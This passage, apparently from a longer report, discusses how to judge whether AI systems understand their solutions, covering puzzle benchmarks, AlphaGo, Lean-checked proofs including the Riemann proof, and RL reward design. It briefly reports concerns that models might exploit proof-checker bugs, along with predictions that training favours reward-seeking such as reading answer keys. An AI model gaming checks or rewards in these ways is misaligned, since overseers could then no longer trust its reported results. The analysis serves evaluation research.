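| Solutions | With insight | Without insight | Odds | Chance of insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Unusual path | 40 | 180 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Unusual path, and success on fresh variants | 36 | 18 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

The unusual path makes insight a little more likely, but the model probably still lacks it. Most of the change comes from the variants.

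A rarer path is not by itself stronger evidence of insight. Suppose one in 5,000 insightful solutions takes a particular path, along with one in 10,000 of the others. Insightful solutions are still twice as likely to take it, so the chance of insight is still 18%. If the path is equally rare in both groups, seeing it does not change the chance of insight at all.

The last row also assumes that, once we know whether a solver has insight, an unusual path doesn't help predict how it will do on the variants. That may be wrong, because a model that found the path by patient search might also solve the variants by searching. If such models pass 45% of the time instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio for the variants falls from nine to two and the final chance of insight is only 31%.

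There is good reason to think that unusual paths often come from search. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers notes in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that language models know a great deal of mathematics and can keep trying after many failed attempts. He suspects that they rely on trying things until they get lucky, while people are better at abandoning unpromising directions early. AI solutions have often amazed experts who later decided that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint.

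Gowers wrote this in early August and expected it to become outdated quickly. The October release only partly fits his account. According to Leech and colleagues, each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, so OpenAI can't have used a swarm of 10,000 agents on every problem. But OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, and the results were only the successes from those attempts. It published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the successes, so outsiders have little evidence of how the model found the rest.

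### Move 37

The most famous unusual path in AI is a move by DeepMind's go program AlphaGo in March 2016, during the second game of a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. At move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, when convention favoured the third or fourth. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. DeepMind later explained that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes the move as a prominent example of "machine-unique knowledge".

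Two games later, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had considered about as unlikely, and it turned the game in his favour. AlphaGo then made several strange moves, which experts judged to be plain errors, and lost. A measure of surprise would have flagged the errors as well as the brilliant moves.

Move 37 is better evidence of insight than most surprising outputs. A network trained on human games put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000, so AlphaGo was probably not copying a familiar human move. AlphaGo's search selected the move despite that low estimate. The program also won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, so it was not a weak player that got lucky once.

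An evaluator would still want to move a few stones so that the same shape no longer works. A player who understands the move should then stop playing it. The same test separates the two solvers of 16/64. One game record can't show whether AlphaGo would pass, but a researcher with a strong go program can run as many variations as they like.

### Scores for novelty

Some benchmarks try to score creativity directly. In *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024), a language model compares each new solution with reference solutions. The model can count a solution as novel if its method is fundamentally different, its intermediate steps vary significantly, its assumptions differ, it is more or less general, or it is significantly simpler or more complex. *CreativityPrism* (2025) reuses criteria from this list and checks correctness separately.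 Except for proofs, the correctness check only compares the final result with a reference.

These rules would treat striking out the sixes in 16/64 as a creative solution, because the result, 1/4, is correct and the method is fundamentally different from dividing the top and bottom by 16. A model could also earn credit for novelty by padding an ordinary solution until it became significantly more complex.

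In code, superficial differences are even easier to produce, since two programs can share no variable names and still do the same thing. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) therefore uses similarity of meaning to find the human solutions closest to the agent's, then has GPT-5 judge on a scale from 0 to 4 whether the approach really differs. To measure whether an attempt is new for the agent itself, the researchers compared three families of automatic measures with human ratings. They regard human raters as the most reliable but too slow for large samples.

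Creativity usually requires value as well as novelty. In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, a model proposes a change to some research code, and the change is kept only if it improves on the current version. This filters out changes that are unusual but useless. However, a program that altered the code at random and kept the improvements would also produce new and valuable changes, without any understanding of why they worked.

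*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) comes closer to measuring insight. Its judge compares two proofs and chooses the one that exposes a deeper structure, shows clearly why the argument works, and teaches a reusable lesson. Because these are qualities of the written proof, a model that had memorized an excellent textbook would score well, and a model that understood its own original but clumsy argument might score poorly. The score is a sensible way to choose which proof to show a student, but testing what the model understood requires giving it a new task.

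### Fresh instances of the same rule

The simplest new task is another example of the same rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a generator for grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC, the benchmark on which Beger and colleagues found correct grids paired with unintended rules. Each generated puzzle is a short program with three parts: a layout for the scene, a selector that picks out objects, and an action that changes them. For example, the program might draw a hollow rectangle among some markers, select whatever is inside the rectangle and colour that green. Because each puzzle is a program, researchers can generate as many examples of its rule as they want.

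The resulting benchmark, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each of 16 concepts. A model sees three worked examples and then has to solve ten new inputs. The researchers checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

The study tested only open-weight models, which lag behind the best closed ones. The strongest, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the individual grids right. It solved at least one of the ten inputs in 93.21% of puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%. A test with one input per puzzle could therefore credit it with many rules it does not apply reliably.

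Neither extreme is a good measure of how many rules the model grasped. If the model had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. Its actual rate is much higher, which suggests that it has a dependable method for some puzzles and not for others. But a solver who knew the rule perfectly and drew each grid correctly 96% of the time would get all ten right in only 66% of puzzles. An evaluator should look at the grid a model got wrong before deciding that a score of nine out of ten means it didn't grasp the rule.

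The results of Beger and colleagues give a rough estimate of how strongly a correct answer on a fresh instance supports the intended rule. In their tests, o3 got the test grid right about 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule and 55% when it stated an unintended one. One correct grid therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.75 in favour of the intended rule. Four independent correct grids would have a combined ratio of about nine, the figure assumed in the calculation above.

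The grids are unlikely to be independent, though, because an unintended rule, such as Claude's lowest-density rule, can work on every grid of a puzzle. New instances are most informative when they vary the feature that distinguishes the rival rules.

A pass is also stronger evidence of insight when the solver has seen few examples of the rule. The researchers trained a small network, VARC, from scratch on the three examples of each puzzle, and it solved all ten inputs in 2% of puzzles. When they trained it on 24 examples of each, it did so in 58.3% of puzzles, more than any of the language models.

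### Transfer to a related problem

A harder test changes the rule but keeps the principle. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games without instructions, does this by adding mechanics from one level to the next. The player has to find out what the controls do and use that knowledge in later levels.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded runs by two models that their makers have since replaced. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions, which looked like a clean win, but its theory that clicking teleported the active character was wrong. The game actually required matching and pushing shapes. The second level could not be solved without doing this, and the model kept clicking each target to try to fill it and never recovered.

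Together, the written reasoning and the later failure make it likely that the model won the first level without understanding it. Either one alone would be weaker evidence, because the written reasoning might not reflect how the model actually played, and the model might have failed later because that level was harder.

A model may fail to transfer a solution even though it understood the original problem. In another game, the same model worked out on the first level that movements were mirrored. On the second level it discovered that the mirror's axis could move, but then imagined rules about punching holes and lost. To test that kind of understanding, an evaluator should add one new difficulty at a time. Both models scored below 0.5% on the benchmark overall, so those scores do little to distinguish partial understanding from none.

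In research mathematics, transfer often means that other people can use the method. Gowers uses the cap-set problem as his standard. It asks how many points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line. The 2016 solution far surpassed the earlier bounds with a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and many further results quickly followed. He would be confident that a model had reached the same level if it produced a proof that surprised him as much. This demanding test can miss insight into small problems, where the method may have no further uses.

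### Taking away the suspected cue

An evaluator who suspects that a model depends on an incidental feature can test this directly by removing the feature and running the model again. One such test replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols, which lowered GPT-5.2's scores. The best changes are ones that would not affect a solver who understood the rule.

Mondorf and colleagues applied the same idea to a network's internal representations. They found that Qwen3.5-27B represents puzzles in similar ways when the puzzles call for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects. They compared each puzzle with two others, only one of which shared its operation. The puzzle with the shared operation was the closer match 73.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. Because the matching puzzles might have looked alike, the researchers repeated the comparison using only visually similar puzzles,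 and the figure was 71.6%. The model therefore seems to represent something more abstract than appearance, but the researchers caution that they have not shown that it uses this information to solve the puzzles.

In research mathematics, the suspected cue is often a half-forgotten paper in the training data, and removing it from a finished model is hard. Gowers points out that an idea that seems to need deep thought may have come from the literature, where someone else had already done the thinking. He suggests experiments with less powerful models that have been partly shielded from the literature, though he expects them to be difficult.

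Another way to rule out memory is to generate new problems. *ALPS* (Xie, Ye and Zhang, 2026) does this with equations that describe how an operation behaves, as a + b = b + a does for addition. The solver must either construct an infinite structure that obeys the equation or prove that none exists, and a computer checks the answer. The generator can produce new equations without limit.

Brute force solves few of these problems. Eight configurations of leading automated provers, which are search programs and not language models, settled 2.2% of 4,141 equations. Twenty times the computing budget added only another 0.6%. If a model solved many of these problems, neither memory nor a standard search would explain its success well. The model might still have used a clever search of its own, so the evaluator would need to check whether its constructions had anything in common.

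### Whether someone else can learn it

If a model has found a real principle, someone else should be able to learn it and use it on new problems. Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

Researchers first searched AlphaZero's internal activity for simple patterns that accompanied its plans over several moves. They treated a pattern as a possible concept only if it was both teachable and novel. A pattern was teachable if another AI agent without the concept could learn it from examples, and novel if the patterns in AlphaZero's own games described it better than those in human games. The novelty test removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the teachability test.

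The pupils were four grandmasters, all among the world's leading players. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines of play for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the number of puzzles each player saw.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
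|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

In one of the puzzles, the natural move is to put White's bishop on e3. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, where Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weaker. In one line of play, this lets White give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. A player who understands the idea knows what it depends on, as the good solver of 16/64 does. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones after it.

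The evidence is encouraging but limited. Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52, but the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The puzzles varied in difficulty, so the later ones may have been easier for some players. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Players sometimes mentioned that move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

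The players may instead have improved because they learned to distrust natural moves, having just seen a series of positions in which the natural move was wrong. The study compared each player only with their own earlier score, so it cannot rule this out. A better test would include similar-looking positions in which the ordinary move is best. A grandmaster who had only learned to distrust natural moves would try AlphaZero's idea in those positions too, while one who had learned the concept would recognize that it didn't work there and play the ordinary move.

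## Machine-checked proofs that nobody yet understands

Computers have verified some proofs line by line that no mathematician can fully explain. A person who checks every step of a proof normally learns something about why it works, but a machine can check the steps without anyone learning anything. The best-known example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026. The proof is correct, but people are still working out how most of it works.

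### What a Lean check establishes

A formal proof spells out every step down to the axioms and the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes that a person could in theory check one by hand, but that the number of steps makes it a job for a computer. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the proof and rejects any step that doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it.

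The kernel does not check whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the theorem becomes false if it is stated for all natural numbers, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement as meaningful but would reject any attempt to prove it.

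Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous. If a statement accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would meet that condition, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

Long definitions make such mistakes harder to spot. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is good evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, but a mistake that only weakened it would not have stopped the proof.

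Some Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that a computer had checked the conjecture's proof.

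Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any such code:

1. Does the formal statement say what the theorem says in ordinary mathematics?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it rely on a bug in Lean?

The last question became more pressing in 2026. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried a model might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen a model do this unasked, but still built con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability.

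### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. The hypothesis says that every zero of this function has real part ½, apart from the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for estimating that number is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

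Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. He said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later called that figure a joke, and the real length is about 60,000 pages.

The maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's questions in order.

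The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof. Dozens of people then compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also found that the Mathlib files used in the check were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a quiet change to a definition.

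Several separately written kernels accepted the proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that another kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. Those theorems also cover the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family related to zeta.

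These checks leave no serious doubt that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians did not learn from them why it is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

The Riemann proof is mysterious because it had no exposition for people to read, not because of the size of its code. Two months earlier, an Anthropic model had produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile them. But Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that this code follows a 1995 exposition of the human proof, so anyone who wants to know why the theorem is true can read that instead.

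### What people have worked out so far

Much of the original code turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter version. Rubinstein confirmed a version with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. McBurnett gives the length as about 300,000 lines, perhaps because of a different version or a different way of counting. Alpöge had expected something like this and admitted that he had not been careful about length.

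A shorter formal proof is still not an explanation, but other people have begun to write one. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an interactive atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into three steps:

1. Arithmetic gives an upper limit on a weighted count of primes, measured against its expected value. The limit is only slightly larger than √x, and it holds throughout certain ranges of x, which start as far out as anyone likes.
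2. Analysis shows that a zero with real part above ½ would break this limit. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would make the count swing by about x^0.6. That is far more than the limit allows once x is large.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is ½. If none lie to the right of the line, none lie to the left either, apart from the trivial ones.

Naskręcki describes the second and third steps as well understood. The first step is harder. It uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that carry information from one kind of highly symmetric function to another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the surprising length of these chains.

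Rubinstein has produced a 265-page guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two smaller estimates, and reduces the main inequality to 13 further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Jimmie Adriazola has written a 73-page account, also drafted by Claude, that lists the steps it takes on trust. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk on the proof.

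Mathematicians therefore understood part of the proof. Within two weeks, they knew its outline and where the difficulty was, but they did not yet have a complete human account of why the central estimate holds.

### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who work on the philosophy of mathematics, deny that certification is enough. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof has a special status because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, since a mathematician can in principle check it alone. For that, they say, a proof must be intelligible, and mathematicians must be able to share and discuss its ideas.

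De Toffoli and Duede are right that someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean verified a proof of it is relying on software. But mathematicians already rely on one another for results too long to check alone. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills well over 10,000 journal pages. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians do this in practice, so their argument depends on what a person could do in principle.

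In principle, a person could also check the formal Riemann proof without software. At one definition or result per minute for eight hours a day, the 1,484,729 items would take more than eight years, and many would need far longer than a minute. At the end, this person might still have no idea why the theorem is true. So a person may be able to check a proof without being able to understand it, because only understanding requires intelligible ideas.

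A readable argument can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, another mathematician released a 940-page draft of a claimed proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI and easier to read than Alpöge's code. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself, so it did not prove the theorem.

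The dispute over such proofs dates to 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. A computer checked more cases than anyone could realistically read. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer had changed what kind of knowledge a proof provides, since mathematicians now relied partly on something like an experiment. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, connects the controversy with Ludwig Wittgenstein's demand that a proof be surveyable, meaning that people can recognize and reproduce it.

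A later formal proof of the four-colour theorem addressed the worry that Appel and Haken's program contained a mistake, but it didn't help readers understand why four colours are enough. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had less to do with doubts about the theorem than with a desire for human understanding. He measured success in mathematics by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly".

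Thurston's standard is a good measure of how much a proof contributes to mathematics but a poor test of whether the theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede have shown that the Riemann proof lacks something mathematicians want from proofs. This is a reason to keep working on the proof, but it doesn't justify calling the Riemann hypothesis an open question.

### The first proof and the right proof

In August 2026, before the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao avoided the argument over the word "proof" in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) by separating five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians absorb it, and giving it a settled place in textbooks. He often calls the work of making a result understood "digestion". In the past, progress on one stage usually helped with the others, but AI has sped up the first two much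 more than the rest.

In the last stage, mathematicians replace a theorem's first proof with its "right" one, which puts the result in its natural setting and connects it with the rest of the field. The two can be very different. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to give a nearly complete proof that equations of the fifth degree have no general solution by roots, and most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel published a proof of the same theorem in six pages.

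An explanation also shows readers which parts of an argument are essential. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe this as a causal narrative that lets mathematicians judge where else an argument might apply. The narrative also makes an informal proof more robust, because someone who knows the strategy can often repair a small mistake. A machine-checked proof doesn't need such repairs, but people still need the narrative to use its methods elsewhere.

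Tao warns that AI-written explanations can fail by being too smooth. A human author tends to slow down at the hard parts, with an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which shows readers where to concentrate. AI text often covers trivial points at length and the new idea only briefly. An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat a fluent write-up as proof that somebody has understood the result.

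His own test is whether the authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on their work. In his view, a proof that nobody can explain "should be viewed as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". This is a sensible rule for deciding what to publish. But "incomplete" is a confusing word for a proof with no logical gaps, and an evaluator should report whether the proof is sound separately from whether anyone can explain it.

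### The value of a settled truth

Other mathematicians put more weight on the first two stages. Thomas Hales, whose proof of the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres also has a formal version, writes that what matters to him about mathematics is its consistency and "its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". By that standard, a certified proof has already achieved a great deal, though Hales does not say that understanding is unimportant, and he was writing six weeks before the Riemann proof.

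The strongest support for this view comes from results that mathematicians had proved only by assuming some form of the hypothesis. One is a test for whether a number is prime, which Gary Miller published in 1976 and Eric Bach later made more precise. It tries a series of smaller numbers called bases. If the generalized hypothesis holds, a number n that passes for every base up to 2(ln n)² must be prime. For a 100-digit number, that means about 106,000 bases. A programmer can now rely on this guarantee without reading Alpöge's code. The practical gain is small, because a different method has given fast, certain answers without the hypothesis since 2002, but the example shows that people can use a theorem without understanding its proof.

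The main objection is that most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true and wanted a proof largely for the new methods it would bring. Yehuda Rav made the general argument in 1999 by imagining a machine that answers any mathematical question typed into it. As Enayat explains, Rav thought that proofs contain methods, strategies and connections to other problems, so an answer alone would leave out most of what mathematicians learn from a proof.

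Lean's output is more useful than a verdict from Rav's machine, because the code contains the whole argument and people can study it. Aaronson expects that once mathematicians understand the ideas in OpenAI's October papers, they will use them for many new things, some of them practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are content to leave that to AI too.

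### Zador's map of the search

The neuroscientist Tony Zador thinks the Riemann proof came from search on a huge scale. He compares Claude to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by looking at far more moves than a person could. On this view, a proof is a path through an enormous tree of arguments, and an AI trained on every field can search for it in places a specialist would not.

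He used Claude to map five Lean proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics to see how widely such proofs range. The Riemann proof covers an effective total of 12 fields, a measure that gives less weight to fields with few steps. In 29% of the links where one step uses another, the two steps belong to different fields. Both figures are the highest among the five proofs, which also include OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and three proofs found by people.

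The classification is rough. A program assigned each file to a field based on the file's name and the names of the results in it, and Zador points out that he is not a mathematician. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, another map of the same code, used a different automatic classifier, which agreed with a language model's reading of the files only about half the time. Small differences between proofs on Zador's map may mean little, though this doesn't show that his figures are wrong.

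Even perfect figures would describe only the finished proof. A mathematician with a deep insight might connect 12 fields, but so might a program that tried millions of combinations. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to know about the failed attempts and how the model chose what to try next. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated work. Alpöge recalls steering Claude towards combining two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting. His account suggests the search had a good deal of direction, but it doesn't show how much of the later progress came from insight.

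### Ideas recovered from opaque results

Some mathematicians call such proofs sterile because they settle a question without teaching anybody anything. We can use two earlier AI results to test whether such proofs remain sterile or are only sterile at first.

The Jacobian conjecture was about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another. The conjecture was that if such a map on complex numbers can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²) can be reversed everywhere by subtracting x² from the second number. In the summer of 2026, the AI model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. Checking it takes only routine algebra, but Weinreich (2026) notes in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that it is much harder to see where the counterexample came from.

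In July, Tao posted a "digestion" of the counterexample on his blog. Weinreich, who opposes the use of AI in mathematics, objects that by Tao's own account the digestion reports thoughts an AI generated. He compares a mathematician who does this to a chess novice who passes moves between two grandmasters. Block used the same example in his argument about intelligence.

This is a fair objection to treating the digestion as a purely human achievement. It is a weaker objection to the ideas, since an explanation that teaches a reader how to construct another counterexample is valuable whoever produced it. But the digestion is poor evidence of how Fable found the counterexample, because it may describe a neat route that the model never took.

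Weinreich also reports that tens of sequel papers appeared within a week. This suggests the counterexample opened up further work. But AI sped up the writing of many of these papers, so their number alone is a poor measure of what people understood.

In the second case, OpenAI's system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof checked in Lean. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing yes or no for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but under the hypothesis it could never fall below some fixed fraction of n. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

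To simplify a proof this quickly, a person or system had to work out which parts were essential, so it is hard to argue that the original was just an unintelligible mass of steps. The simplification doesn't prove that a human understood the proof, because AI can shorten proofs too, as Claude did with the Riemann code. Better evidence would be a researcher using the central idea to solve a different problem.

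The Riemann proof may already have passed an early version of that test. McBurnett reports that within ten days Axiom had extended the method to the corresponding hypothesis for whole families of number fields, which are systems that enlarge the ordinary fractions. The extension's Lean code still assumes three published theorems without proving them. The extension suggests that the method can be reused, although Axiom is a company that builds AI systems.

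These examples show that some opaque proofs contain ideas worth extracting, but not that all of them do. Some theorems may be true only because a very large number of separate cases all happen to work out, and mathematicians might never find a shorter proof of one of those.

### What credit each stage supports

An evaluator can use Tao's stages to credit the Riemann proof before mathematicians have finished studying it. The judgements in the last column go further than Tao does.

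| Stage | State of the Riemann proof in early December 2026 | Credit it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | Alpöge and Claude have done this | Little until someone checks it |
| Verification | Complete | Full marks for soundness; others can rely on the theorem |
| Explanation | The outline is clear, but written accounts of the central estimate have gaps | Credit to those who explain it |
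| Absorption by other mathematicians | Just beginning, with one conditional extension | Evidence that the proof contains reusable ideas |
| A settled place in textbooks | Not begun | Credit for a lasting change to the field |

Credit at the later stages may go to different people. Weinreich proposes that anyone who can demonstrate an authoritative understanding of a result should be able to claim co-ownership of it, even after publication. That would reward the people now working through the Riemann proof, but not someone who had only typed the prompt.

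None of these stages directly measures Claude's own insight. A proof can contain a reusable idea even if the system that wrote the proof would not recognize where else the idea applies. The Lean code also cannot show how to divide the credit between Claude and Alpöge.

An evaluator could test Claude with a case where the conclusion is false. The Davenport–Heilbronn function has a symmetry like the zeta function's, but some of its zeros lie off the line where the real part is ½. A solver who understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should be able to say which step fails for this function.

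## When the grade is also the training reward

Giving full marks to a lucky answer makes one score too high in an evaluation, but during training it makes the lucky method more common. Developers teach language models to solve problems largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and a training program adjusts the network so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Any habit that tends to go with a high reward will become more common, including habits the developer never noticed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

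### How the two rewards work

One common method is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another:

1. The model writes several solutions to one problem.
2. A grader gives each solution a reward, r.
3. The training program works out each solution's advantage, which is r minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
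4. The program changes the network so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

With an outcome reward, the reward r depends only on the final answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The grader reads the steps when giving a process reward, and r may be the share of correct steps or a mark for the whole argument.

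Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 eight times. Twice it divides the top and bottom by 16, twice it strikes out the sixes, and four times it gets a wrong answer. The process grader here gives 1 to a sound solution and 0 to any other.

| Attempts | Outcome reward | Advantage | Process reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that divide by 16 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Two that strike out the sixes | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
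| Four with a wrong answer | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The outcome reward strengthens both methods equally. If training continued on this one fraction until the model no longer gave wrong answers, it might still strike out the sixes half the time.

Real training uses thousands of problems, which helps a great deal because striking out digits gives the wrong answer for almost every other fraction. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, describe the general case with a short formula. Let α be the share of attempts with valid reasoning, and ε the chance that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the average outcome reward is

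α + ε(1 − α).

The second term is the reward for luck, and Ye and colleagues stress the harm it does. But the formula also explains why outcome rewards often work. A valid attempt earns 1 and an invalid one earns ε on average, so valid reasoning has a lead of 1 − ε. If invalid attempts succeed one time in twenty, the lead is 0.95. On true-or-false questions it is only 0.5. On a problem whose answer the model has memorized, ε is close to 1 and the lead almost vanishes. Mang and colleagues likewise argue that an outcome reward reinforces miracle steps, which are sudden jumps to a correct value, instead of correcting them.

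A wide variety of problems also doesn't protect against a shortcut that works on all of them, such as reading the answer key. Apollo Research's framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

### The first comparisons

The 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, which found similar final-answer accuracy but different rates of bad reasoning, also tested outcome and process rewards in repeated rounds of training. In the outcome version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on those with the right answer. In the process version, the model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, and a reward model, trained to predict a grader's judgement, picked the best one before the solution continued. The reward model had been trained on 1,560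 solutions in which people marked the first major mistake.

At best, 12.4% of the outcome-trained model's correct answers came from solutions with at least one wrong step. The figure for the process-trained model was 3.8%, though it had also learned from solutions written by people. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the outcome-trained model had to work out how many he uses every two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got 12. Because 12 is correct, an outcome reward would not discourage the false statement.

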